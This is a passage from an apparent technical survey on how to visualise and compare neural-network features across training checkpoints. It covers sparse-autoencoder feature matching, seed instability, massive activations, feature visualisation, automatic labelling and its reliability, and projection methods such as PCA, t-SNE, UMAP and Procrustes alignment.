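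The simplest alternative is to pair every component with its nearest neighbour and let several share a partner. In large comparisons between seeds, this makes little difference. Paulo and Belrose got essentially the same fraction of shared features either way. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the two methods produced nearly identical sets of matched features, with an overlap of 0.978 on a scale from 0 to 1. But these are totals over thousands of features from one unchanged network, so they don't show that one-to-one matching is safe when a figure is meant to find mergers. A figure about individual features should list each one's closest counterpart as well as its assigned partner.

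### Splitting and merging

Any rule based on a cut-off has trouble when one feature splits into several. Suppose a broad feature's direction is the average of $n$ narrower ones at right angles to each other. Its cosine with each is $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.71 for two and 0.58 for three. With a cut-off of 0.7, a split into two barely counts as continuity, and a split into three looks like one feature disappearing and three new ones appearing.

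If a rare on-off feature divides its inputs equally among $n$ successors, its correlation with each is also about $1/\sqrt{n}$. When $n$ such features merge into one, the numbers are the same with the checkpoints reversed.

Real splits are less clean. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of two sizes on an image model. One feature in the small dictionary responded to golden retrievers. In the dictionary four times as large, six features resembled it, including features for fur, tails, muzzle shapes and puppies. Their cosine similarities to the original ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, so a cut-off of 0.7 would count some as counterparts and reject others. A one-to-one matching could link at most one of them to the original, and the rest would look new unless they resembled another feature in the small dictionary.

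The image model was the same in both cases, and only the dictionary and the number of features allowed to be active at once had changed. A figure that used a larger dictionary for the later checkpoint could therefore show concepts becoming more specialised even if training had not made them so. The SAE's settings have to stay fixed across the panels. Even then, when a feature splits into several in the dictionary, the network's own representation may not have split.

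### Gradual replacement

Suppose a feature's direction turns by 40° between the first and second checkpoints, then continues turning in the same plane by another 40° between the second and third. Each step has a cosine of 0.77, which passes a cut-off of 0.7, but the cosine between the first and third checkpoints is only 0.17. Whether the first and third count as the same feature therefore depends on whether they are compared directly or through the second checkpoint.

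Strict identity is transitive (if A is B and B is C, then A is C), but similarity above a cut-off is not. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of just under 46°, so two such steps can add up to a little more than a right angle, leaving no similarity between A and C. The same applies to correlations, because a correlation is the cosine between two lists of activations after subtracting each list's average. Guaranteeing a similarity of at least 0.5 after six steps requires limiting each step to 10°, which means a cut-off of about 0.985.

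That is the worst case, in which every step turns the same way. If each step turns in a direction unrelated to the earlier ones, the similarities multiply instead, so six steps of 0.9 give an overall similarity of about 0.53, and six steps of 0.7 give about 0.12.

Stecher and colleagues define a feature's lineage as a chain of matches between successive checkpoints. This is a reasonable definition of descent, but a feature can descend from an earlier one without resembling it, because small changes between checkpoints can add up. Showing that the feature still detects what it detected at the start requires a direct comparison between the first and last checkpoints in the chain.

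Lineages also depend on which checkpoints were saved. Without the middle checkpoint in the example, the feature appears to die, but with twenty checkpoints in between, every link looks almost perfect. To account for this, a timeline can draw the chain and print the similarity between its first and last members beside it.

### How often features recur when only the seed changes

If an SAE feature is missing at the next checkpoint, training may have removed it, or the new SAE may have divided up the same activations differently. To find out how often the second happens, one can train several SAEs on a single checkpoint, changing only the seed.

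Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on the sixth MLP block of Pythia-160M, a small language model. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both, but different random seeds. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights both paired it with the same feature in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of features were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of the features in an average SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

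Some of the unmatched features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its written description predicted its activity well (0.865 out of 1), yet its similarity to its assigned partner was only 0.10. A clear label is therefore poor evidence that a feature would be found again. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of activation space, not a list of the features "truly used" by the model.

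Gerasimov and colleagues measured how often each feature recurs across SAEs. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and, for every feature in one SAE, counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature's. On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other SAEs, but few features were near that average. About 52% recurred in at least 95% of the SAEs, while about 10% recurred in at most 5%. Switching off randomly chosen stable features harmed the SAE's reconstructions and the model's predictions much more than switching off four times as many unstable ones.

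These figures are compatible with the 42%, because the model, the dictionary size and the definition of a match all differ. Even small differences in the definition matter. For instance, *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses the absolute value of the cosine, so two features that write exactly opposite vectors count as similar.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different seeds span much the same subspace, even though the individual directions differ. A small example shows how this is possible. Let one SAE use the three coordinate axes as its features, and let another use

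$$\tfrac13(2,-1,2),\qquad \tfrac13(2,2,-1),\qquad \tfrac13(-1,2,2).$$

These vectors also have length one and are at right angles to each other, so both sets span the whole three-dimensional space. But the highest cosine between vectors from different sets is 0.67, so at a cut-off of 0.7 the two SAEs share no features.

The idea of comparing groups predates SAEs. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues aligned separately trained networks by matching neurons one to one, one to many and many to many. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) develops a theory of similarity based on the subspaces that groups of neurons span. For unstable SAE features, a plot of the shared subspace is probably more trustworthy than a plot with one line per feature. However, a subspace is much harder to name, so this approach loses most of what made features attractive.

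Too little training does not seem to fully explain seed dependence. When Gerasimov and colleagues extended SAE training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8%. They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of those features were stable across seeds, although many still received convincing automatic descriptions. Recurrence across seeds therefore helps distinguish features of a trained network from those of a random one, which a convincing description does not reliably do.

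### Attempts to make features more consistent

The basic SAE from the first section, which penalises total activity, is much more consistent than the TopK type. In the GPT-2 comparison at similar sparsity, 81% of its features were stable, against 52% for TopK, but it explained less of the variance in the activations (83% against 89%). Gerasimov and colleagues had some success avoiding this trade-off by pooling features from many runs and starting a new SAE from those that recurred most often.

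Instead of using an encoder, Choi and colleagues solve a small optimisation problem for each input to find the best sparse combination, then update the dictionary. Across four small models, the average cosine between matched features from different seeds was 0.84, and the average correlation between their activations was 0.78. The cosine was 17.6% higher than the average for six types of SAE but only 1.9% higher than the best of them, while the correlation was 13.3% higher than the best. The method takes more computation to train, and Choi and colleagues did not test it on models with billions of parameters.

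One control experiment shows that duplicate features can inflate agreement. A version of the method without its penalty on similar features reached a cosine of 0.85 on an image model, compared with 0.78 for the full method. But 5,564 of its 12,288 features were near-duplicates, and its score fell once they were removed. Matches are easy to find in a dictionary with many copies of the same few directions, so a figure for agreement should come with a count of duplicates.

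### Massive activations

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that the most important features tended not to recur across training runs in seven of ten language models. They trained TopK SAEs on the middle layer of each model, usually with five seeds, using 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text. They counted a feature as shared if its best decoder cosine in the other SAE was at least 0.7, and ranked features by how much zero ablation raised the model's loss. In the worst-affected models, an average of about 47 of the top 50 features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features.

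The cause is a small number of huge values, called massive activations, in a few dimensions at a few token positions. As a result, 70% to 99.9% of the variance in these layers lies along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1). A TopK SAE can reconstruct that direction in infinitely many ways. Suppose PC1 is the vector (1, 0, 0). An SAE trained with one seed might learn the features (0.28, 0.96, 0) and (0.28, −0.96, 0), and an SAE trained with another might learn (0.28, 0, 0.96) and (0.28, 0, −0.96). In either SAE, multiplying both features by about 1.79 and adding them gives (1, 0, 0), because the parts outside PC1 cancel. Yet the cosine similarity between a feature from one SAE and a feature from the other is only 0.08.

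The cancellation also explains why these features seem so important. Removing both leaves a squared error of 1, but removing only one leaves about 3.2 because nothing cancels the other's large sideways part. Delisle and Tan tested this explanation in four models. Removing only the part of each top feature that lies outside PC1 reproduced 88% to 100% of the average damage. A large ablation effect can therefore come from how an SAE divided up one direction, and be weak evidence of what the feature represents in the model.

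They then trained SAEs on activations without the PC1 part and added that part back to the reconstruction afterwards. The percentages of shared features changed as follows:

| Model | Variance along PC1 | Top 50, standard | Top 50, PC1 removed | All features, standard | All features, PC1 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97% | 5.5% | 73% | 47% | 44% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6% | 99.5% | 48% | 61% |
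| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 39.5% | 94.5% | 66% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78% | 87% | 93.5% | 58% | 62% |

Across the affected models, sharing among the top 50 features rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%, while sharing across the whole dictionary stayed between 44% and 68%. The confound therefore makes agreement look far too low in pictures of the most important features, but explains little of the disagreement between complete dictionaries. It probably isn't the main reason for Paulo and Belrose's low figures either, though their SAEs take the output of MLP blocks as input rather than the residual stream.

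The result is also compatible with the finding that stable features matter more. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random samples from large groups, whereas the features that together rebuild PC1 make up only about 1% of a dictionary. Across all features, Delisle and Tan found a weak positive relation between importance and recurrence. The problem is with the highest-ranked features, which are the ones people look at when choosing features for a figure.

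Some remedies are easier than retraining. Leaving out features whose squared cosine with PC1 is 0.01 or more raised sharing among the top 50 to between 77.5% and 96%. In GPT-2, ignoring the first token of each text when ranking features raised it from 5.5% to 70%. Changing the ablation also helped. When Delisle and Tan replaced a feature's nonzero activations with other nonzero values from the same feature, instead of zero, GPT-2's top 50 were already 83% shared. The same change brought Pythia-1.4B to only 27.5%, so it doesn't work well for every model. Crosscoders had the same problem, with 3–4% of their top features shared before PC1 was removed and 83–93% afterwards.

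If a figure shows the 50 most important features at steps 10,000 and 20,000, and only five match, training may not have replaced the other 45. In a model like GPT-2, two SAEs trained on the *same* checkpoint could differ that much. The figure needs a third panel showing step 10,000 again with a different SAE seed. If only five features match between the two step-10,000 panels, the comparison gives no evidence that training changed the other 45, whereas 40 matches would make training a much better explanation for the difference.

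## Showing and naming what a component responds to

Matching can show that a feature at step 10,000 is still there at step 20,000, but not what it responds to. To show what a component responds to, figures usually give the inputs that activate it most, a synthetic input optimised to activate it, or a short description written by a language model. These all condense thousands of activations into something small enough to print, so they can change when the component has barely changed, or fail to reflect a large change in it.

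Researchers developed the picture-based methods on convolutional networks, which process images. A channel in such a network is a single neuron applied at every position in the image. Several of the image studies below use Inception V1, also called GoogLeNet, which classifies photographs from the ImageNet collection.

### The inputs that activate a component most

To find the inputs that activate a component most strongly, one runs the network on a large dataset, records the component's activation on every input and shows the top few. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) shows the nine strongest activations of each channel next to the image patches that produced them. It also shows how channels change during training by displaying their strongest activation across all training images at successive stages.

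A sequence of top images from successive checkpoints can exaggerate change. Suppose a channel's activation is 5.1 on a photo of a dog and 5.0 on a photo of a wheel, and a little more training swaps the two values. The top image changes from a dog to a wheel, which looks like a new function, although neither activation changed by more than 2%. The sequence can also hide change if the top image stays the same while the channel stops responding to everything else. It is safer to pool the top images from all checkpoints into one fixed set and plot the channel's activation on the whole set at each checkpoint.

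*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) presents a tool that shows the activations in each layer live as a trained network processes a webcam stream. The weights stay fixed, so any change in the activations comes from a change in the input.

### Images made by optimisation

Feature visualisation means making an image that strongly activates a component instead of searching for one. The usual method starts from random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the activation, adjusts the pixels to raise it, and repeats. The aim is to find

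$$x^*=\arg\max_x\;\big[\,a(x)-\lambda R(x)\,\big]$$

where $a(x)$ is the component's activation on image $x$, $R(x)$ is a penalty for looking unnatural, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Adding such a penalty, or constraining the image in some other way, is called regularisation.

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) explains that without regularisation, optimisation mostly finds noisy patterns that activate the component strongly but don't occur in real images. Penalising differences between neighbouring pixels or blurring the image at every step suppresses the noise. Shifting, rotating or rescaling the image slightly before each step leaves only patterns that still activate the component after these changes. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) reports that random shifts often give crisp images but don't prevent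 unnatural colours or repeated fragments.

The penalty also shapes the result. A unit that reads a row of four pixels, each between 0 and 1, with weights (3, −1, 3, −1) detects alternating light and dark. Without a penalty, the best image is (1, 0, 1, 0). If $R$ is the sum of squared differences between neighbours and $\lambda=1$, the best image is (1, 0.75, 1, 0.5), which has much less contrast. If training then doubles the weights, the unit still detects the same pattern, but the best image becomes (1, 0.5, 1, 0) because the penalty counts for less relative to the activation. A series of such images would seem to show the unit becoming more selective. Dividing the activation by its average on a fixed set of photographs before optimising removes the artefact in this example.

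A stronger form of regularisation restricts the search to images that a separately trained generator can produce. The results look more realistic, but Olah and colleagues warn that it may be unclear what came from the network and what from the generator. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) checked this in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, using a network trained on photographs with swapped colour channels. The synthetic images seemed to follow the swapped colours, so the generator had not simply imposed normal ones.

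Optimisation normally gives one extreme image, which may show only part of what the component detects. Olah and colleagues therefore optimised several images together and rewarded differences between them. For one unit, the single image looked like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. Some of the varied images had no eyes, which suggested that the unit mostly detected fur texture. Photographs from the dataset broadly supported this, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur.

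Researchers can use synthetic images to track what a network's units respond to during training, without depending on a fixed set of photographs. In *Understanding Learning Dynamics of Neural Representations via Feature Visualization at Scale*, Kuntala, Ponce and colleagues (2023) made over one million such images for the hidden units of a convolutional network at different stages of training. They used SimCLR, which trains a network without labels to match two altered copies of the same image. When the alterations included colour jitter, which changes colours at random, the high-level features kept diversifying throughout training. Without jitter, the low-level features were more diverse but the high-level ones developed less.

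A plausible reason is that two copies with the same colours are easy to pair by colour alone, so complex features are less necessary. But the comparison is between sets of synthetic images, whose diversity also depends on the optimisation settings and the scale of the activations. Attributing the difference to jitter would also require several seeds for each version.

### Activation atlases

A network rarely uses one neuron alone, so pictures of single neurons can miss important combinations. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) made pictures of common combinations. They ran a million ImageNet photographs through Inception V1 and recorded the vector of activations at one random position in each. They then used a program called UMAP to place the vectors on a plane, with similar ones close together. They divided the plane into a grid,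 averaged the vectors in each cell and used optimisation to make an image for each average. In the resulting grid of images, animal heads, for example, gradually give way to fur, legs and ground.

The averaging can hide differences between the vectors in a cell. If a cell contains the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the picture shows (0.5, 0.5), which may not resemble any vector the network produced. Carter and colleagues also note that the picture depends on the sample of photographs, the settings of the layout program and the size of the grid.

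Their atlas was still good enough to suggest an experiment. In the region that supports the class "great white shark", one picture seemed to combine a shark's teeth and pink mouth with the red stitching on a baseball. Adding a small baseball to a photo of a grey whale changed the network's answer to "great white shark". Carter and colleagues tested ten such additions on 1,000 images each, and the network's answer changed to the intended class for about two in five images. This success rate doesn't measure how accurate atlases are in general, because the researchers designed the additions by hand and say that not all comparisons between classes reveal such patterns.

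Atlases are much less useful for following training. Carter and colleagues say that it is hard to learn anything by comparing the atlases of two slightly different models. The same problem applies to two checkpoints, which are slightly different versions of one model. Even in atlases of neighbouring layers, similar features appear in unrelated places. The next section covers layouts that stay comparable.

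### Written descriptions and their scores

Captions and lists of components need written descriptions. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write them automatically. GPT-4 received text marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responded to. In a separate step, GPT-4 used only the explanation to predict the neuron's activations, and the explanation was scored by how well the predictions matched the real activations.

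OpenAI published explanations of all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2, but said that the vast majority scored poorly and that GPT-4 did worse than humans. Scores rose when a more capable model wrote the explanations, so these results are best read as a starting point. *SAEExplainer* (2026) trains a model to write explanations and compares its labels for SAE features with those on the website Neuronpedia. On one measure, the trained model's labels scored 68.0 and Neuronpedia's scored 49.0, with a 95% confidence interval of 13.7 to 24.3 for the difference. The labels on a public site may therefore be much worse than they could be.

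Labels for the same component may also disagree. Neuronpedia has three labels for component 995 in layer 6 of GPT-2 Small. One is about bills before a legislature and the letters "il" in "Epilogue", another is the word "before", and the third is about transitions and actions over time. None of the three has a score. By contrast, the four labels for component 313 in the same layer all concern time, and two of them mention the past. A figure that prints only one label per component does not show whether its labels agree.

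van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, compared four common ways of scoring a label. In each, a language model sees the label and does a different task:

- In simulation, it predicts the activation on every token, and the score is the correlation with the real activations.
- In detection, it decides which whole texts activate the component. The score is roughly the chance that it ranks an activating text above a random one, so guessing gives 0.5.
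- Fuzzing is similar, but the model judges whether the marked tokens within a text are the ones that activate the component.
- For purity, it rates how well texts match the label, and the score is high if the strongest activations fall on the matching texts.

*Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) adapts feature visualisation to text. It criticises earlier work that trained a model to write explanations, because the explanations then depend on a second black box. Scoring a label by how well it predicts activations partly addresses this objection, since a bad label should predict them badly however it was produced. But the scorer is usually a language model too, so the score also needs testing.

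### Are the examples representative?

Giving a component a label such as "dog-fur detector" based on a picture assumes that the examples are representative of the inputs that activate the component, that the label fits weak activations as well as strong ones, and that it holds beyond the dataset the examples came from. Any of these assumptions can be false even when the pattern in the picture is obvious.

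*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tests whether example images help people predict activations. In the main experiment, ten participants saw reference images for a channel of Inception V1 and then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic reference images and 92% with strongly activating photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs.

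A second experiment with 23 people gave the same ordering. When participants saw only one reference image, accuracy fell to 65% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs. Experts did no better than lay people, and channels chosen as easy to interpret gave only slightly better results than randomly chosen ones.

The experiment shows that synthetic images are informative but a poor replacement for photographs. However, the reference and test photographs came from the same dataset, so the test does not distinguish what activates a unit from what merely accompanies it. Olah and colleagues defend optimisation because it separates the two. If a channel detects fins, and most fins in the dataset appear against blue water, a participant who mistakenly looks for blue water will often choose correctly. Finding out how the channel would respond if the water were green requires an intervention.

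Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested whether Inception V1 processes a synthetic image for a class in the same way as photographs of that class. They compared the activations in each layer on a scale where 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The synthetic images scored close to 0 through about the first two-thirds of the layers, and similarity rose only after that. So a synthetic image of a cat can strongly activate the "cat" unit through earlier units that photographs of cats don't activate much.

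Geirhos and colleagues also built networks that produce deliberately wrong images. In one, they gave every unit in the last layer a synthetic image belonging to another unit, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Such tampering requires access to the model, so it matters mainly when an auditor relies on pictures of a network that someone else built. The comparison of activations is more worrying for ordinary use, though it covers only one method and the last-layer units of one network. They recommend using feature visualisation to explore, not to confirm, and always together with dataset examples.

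Newer methods try to make the images more natural. *VITAL* (2025) does this by matching statistical distributions, and reports more understandable results with fewer artefacts. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) applies feature visualisation to vision transformers as well as convolutional networks. These methods need the same check, because a natural-looking image may not activate the units that photographs activate.

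The best evidence on representativeness for automatic labels comes from van der Ben and colleagues. They took about 250 features per experiment from SAEs on Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B, and varied one part of the procedure at a time. They measured reliability as the share of score variation that comes from lasting differences between features. A value near 1 means features keep their scores when the procedure changes, and a value near 0 means one score barely helps predict the next. The first number in each cell below is for Pythia and the second is for Apertus.

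| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Model writing the label | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

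The row for random draws is the most damaging, because the feature and the collection of texts are unchanged. The ten features with the best simulation, detection or purity scores on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as chance would predict, or less. The problem is not visible in averages. Pythia's mean detection score, for instance, stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of texts.

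Reliability can be low even when the labels are good. If all the features had equally good labels, the lasting differences between them would be zero, and so would this measure. But when reliability is low, a figure that shows "the ten best-labelled features" at two checkpoints would probably show almost entirely different features at each, even if training had changed nothing. Scoring the same checkpoint twice, with new examples the second time, would reveal this.

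The wording of a label can also suggest whether the feature would appear in another SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues compared explanations of stable and unstable features, using only explanations with a detection score above 0.7. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of explanations for unstable features and 11.3% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% for unstable features and 32.0% for stable ones. If a label describes a string of letters, there is therefore reason to check for the feature in an SAE trained with another seed before following it through training.

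### Weak activations

Top examples show only a component's strongest activations, so a label based on them can be wrong about the rest. Suppose that in 100,000 tokens a component has an activation of 10 on 100 uses of "before" in texts about legislation, 2 on 900 other words about time, and 0 everywhere else. The label "before, in legislation" misses 90% of the tokens on which the component is active. Yet a simulation that predicts 10 for those 100 tokens and 0 for all the others has a correlation of 0.86 with the real activations. The label would also score well on detection, which compares the top texts with random ones, so the 900 weaker cases barely affect the score.

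Geirhos and colleagues prove more generally that the images producing a unit's highest and lowest activations do not determine how it responds to other images. Two units can share both images and both activation values, yet one may stay near the minimum on almost every other image while the other stays near the maximum. For a unit whose activation lies between 0 and 1, the best guarantee comes from predicting 0.5 for every other image, which is never wrong by more than 0.5. Knowing that the unit belongs to a trained neural network does not improve this guarantee.

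This worst case is compatible with the 82% accuracy in the human experiments, where synthetic images usually helped. But Borowski and colleagues also took their test photographs from the extremes of the range, to give participants the best chance of success, so their experiment doesn't show whether people could predict moderate activations. A figure can cover more of the range by showing examples from several activation levels, such as the top 1%, the middle and the lowest nonzero values, with the label scored separately at each level. If the label fits only the top level, the caption should state this.

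### Other data

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed that the same neuron can seem to deserve a different label on each dataset, even though any one dataset would support its label confidently. They ran BERT, an early language model from Google, on 624,712 sentences from four collections and listed the sentences that most activated each neuron. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top questions from the website Quora were about the meanings of songs. The top sentences from one set of Wikipedia passages began with dates and described events. The top sentences from novels described people taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

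To see how common this was, pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons, but in only 14% of the sets of random sentences. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Sets from random directions in activation space had patterns about as often as sets from neurons (82%), so an obvious pattern was not evidence that the neuron was special.

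Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences in its activation space. Sentences from the four collections occupy different regions, and nearby sentences within a region tend to have similar meanings. The most extreme sentences in almost any direction are therefore likely to resemble one another, but which sentences are most extreme depends on the collection. Annotators' habits also contributed, since some found patterns much more readily than others.

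In this study, a "neuron" is one of the 768 coordinates of BERT's final vector for a sentence, not a neuron inside an MLP block. The first section gave reasons to expect less meaning from such coordinates, so the illusion may be milder for MLP neurons and SAE features. The study also found some directions along which certain common words became steadily more or less frequent in all four collections, though this was true of only 1.9% of the pairs of neurons and words tested.

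The 2026 results suggest that SAE features have not solved the problem. In the table above, reliability across collections of texts is poor for every score. Specialisation may explain part of this, since a feature for programming code has little to respond to on Wikipedia. But van der Ben and colleagues found the same instability between the Pile and C4, two general collections of text, where specialisation is a much weaker explanation. A label should therefore come with the name of the collection it was based on.

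### A label from the final checkpoint

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) observe in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* that most research into the mechanisms of language models examines a single snapshot, at the end of pre-training. Component labels usually come from that snapshot too. Reusing them for earlier checkpoints makes every earlier version of a component look like an unfinished version of the last one. Writing a new label at each checkpoint avoids this, but the new labels can differ merely because different examples were sampled or a different model wrote them.

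One way out is to write labels at both checkpoints and test each label at both. Suppose a component gets the label "numbers" at step 10,000 and "dates" at step 20,000, with these simulation scores:

| Label | Score at step 10,000 | Score at step 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| "numbers", written at step 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| "dates", written at step 20,000 | 0.35 | 0.85 |

The full table shows that the component already had a clear function, which then narrowed. A timeline that used only the final label would instead show a date detector emerging, with its score rising from 0.35 to 0.85. If both labels had scored about 0.8 at both checkpoints, they would more likely be two descriptions of the same behaviour.

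The test texts should include strong and weak examples from both checkpoints, because examples chosen at the end of training may contain few numbers that aren't dates. The scores should also use several random draws, because a single draw can affect them a lot. If both labels score poorly at some earlier step, the component may not have formed yet, or it may have had a function that neither label describes. The figure should then mark it as "no adequate label" at that step, not as inactive.

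## Maps of internal activity that stay comparable across training

A projection, or map, can show thousands of activation vectors at once as dots, whereas a written label covers one component at a time. To show training, researchers usually draw one map per checkpoint and look at which dots have moved. But dots can also move for reasons unrelated to the network, which is one reason Carter and colleagues found it hard to learn anything from the activation atlases of two similar models.

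### What a dot stands for

Recording the activation of every neuron in a 64-neuron layer on each of 1,000 fixed photographs gives a table with 1,000 rows and 64 columns. Plotting the rows gives a map with one dot per photograph, in which two dots are close if the layer responds similarly to both photographs. Plotting the columns gives a map with one dot per neuron, in which two dots are close if the neurons respond to the same photographs. A moving dot therefore represents a change in the layer's response to a photograph in the first map, and a change in a neuron's responses across the photographs in the second.

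| A dot is | Its coordinates before projection | What a real move means |
|---|---|---|
| an input | the activations of a whole layer on that input | the network processes the input differently |
| a hidden unit, such as a neuron | its activations on a fixed list of inputs | the unit responds to different inputs |
| a token in its context | one number per attention head | the heads' part in predicting the token has changed |
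| the whole network | all its weights | training has changed the weights |

### Movement without change

Suppose a map has two dots, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and at the next checkpoint they are at (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The second map is the first rotated by 90°, so the dots are still √2 (about 1.41) apart, but the change looks large because each dot has moved by that same distance.

A map may rotate between checkpoints because of the network, whose residual stream has no fixed coordinates, or because of the method used to draw it. For example, principal component analysis (PCA) projects data onto the directions along which they vary most, but it does not fix the sign of each direction. A PCA map can therefore be mirrored from one checkpoint to the next even if the data barely change.

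Procrustes alignment removes such rotations and reflections. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the positions of the same dots in two maps, with one row per dot and both maps centred on their averages. The method looks for the rotation or reflection $R$ that brings the second map as close as possible to the first:

$$R^*=\arg\min_{R^\top R=I}\;\|X-YR\|^2=UV^\top,\qquad\text{where } Y^\top X=U\Sigma V^\top$$

The last expression is the singular value decomposition of $Y^\top X$, a standard calculation that gives the answer directly. In the example, both dots return exactly to their old positions.

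Alignment is a mistake when each axis has a fixed meaning. In the output layer of a classifier, (1, 0) might stand for "certainly a cat" and (0, 1) for "certainly a dog". If the network starts labelling every cat a dog and every dog a cat, the two dots swap places. Procrustes alignment would swap them back, so the map would show no change, even though the network now gets every label wrong.

### Why alignment cannot repair separate t-SNE or UMAP maps

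t-SNE and UMAP are nonlinear methods that work out which points are near neighbours in the original space, then arrange dots on the plane so that neighbours stay together. The distances between separate groups have much less influence on the result.

Three tight groups of dots, A, B and C, might appear at 0, 4 and 8 along a line. Another run on the same data might put A at 4, B at 0 and C at 8. Every dot still has the same close neighbours, so both arrangements satisfy the method about equally well. Procrustes alignment can't turn the second map into the first, because rotations and reflections preserve distances, and the distance between A and C has halved. The best alignment leaves the second map as it is, so A and B each appear to have moved by 4.

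*Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour* (2020), by Li, Zhao and Scheidegger, follows a small classifier of handwritten digits through 99 epochs, or passes through the training data. The network began to stabilise around epoch 30, but t-SNE and UMAP maps made separately for each epoch still differed a lot between epochs 30, 31 and 32, and continued to differ up to epoch 99.

It is easy to read too much into even a single map. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviews 136 papers and reports interviews with researchers who use these methods. It concludes that misuse has become increasingly common, and that people often use the maps to study relationships between clusters even though the distances between clusters are often wrong. In a demonstration on simple two-dimensional data, t-SNE and UMAP separated the clusters well but did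 not preserve the distances between points. densMAP and UMATO preserved distances better, and Jeon and colleagues say that this also helps them show how dense each cluster is.

*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) covers biology, chemistry, physics and business, where PCA is much more common than t-SNE or UMAP. It finds that researchers use projections both to explore data and to confirm hypotheses, in ways that may lead to bias or spurious interpretations. The distortions come from the methods, so they also apply to maps of neural networks, though neither study is specifically about those. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) recommends testing anything found with UMAP by experiment.

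### One linear projection for all checkpoints

Researchers proposed the next four remedies between 2019 and 2022 and tested them on small networks or image classifiers. The remedies are now historical, but they differ in what they hold fixed, and anyone designing a newer map still has to choose what to hold fixed.

Li, Zhao and Scheidegger hold the projection itself fixed. For each image, their digit classifier outputs ten probabilities, $p_0$ to $p_9$. A linear projection assigns each digit $c$ a point $h_c$ on the screen and draws the image at

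$$y=\sum_{c=0}^{9}p_c\,h_c$$

An image to which the network assigns a 50% probability of being a 3 and a 50% probability of being an 8 therefore appears halfway between the points for 3 and 8. Because the points for the digits stay in the same place at every epoch, an image's dot moves only if its probabilities change.

This made it easy to see that the network, oddly, learned most digits early but did not recognise 1s until epoch 14 or 7s until epoch 21. The dots for each of these two digits moved suddenly at that point. The change was hard to find in t-SNE and UMAP maps of the same epochs because all the other dots moved too. Those maps violated the correspondence principle from the section on diagrams, since a change in one class should not rearrange the rest.

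A fixed projection still loses information. If the points for 0, 1, 2 and 3 are the corners of a square, in that order, an image whose probability is split equally between 0 and 2 lands in the centre, as does one split equally between 1 and 3. The Grand Tour moves smoothly through many random projections, so that images that coincide in one view separate in another. PCA would not help much here, because the probabilities vary by similar amounts in many directions and the first two components capture little more of the variation than the third.

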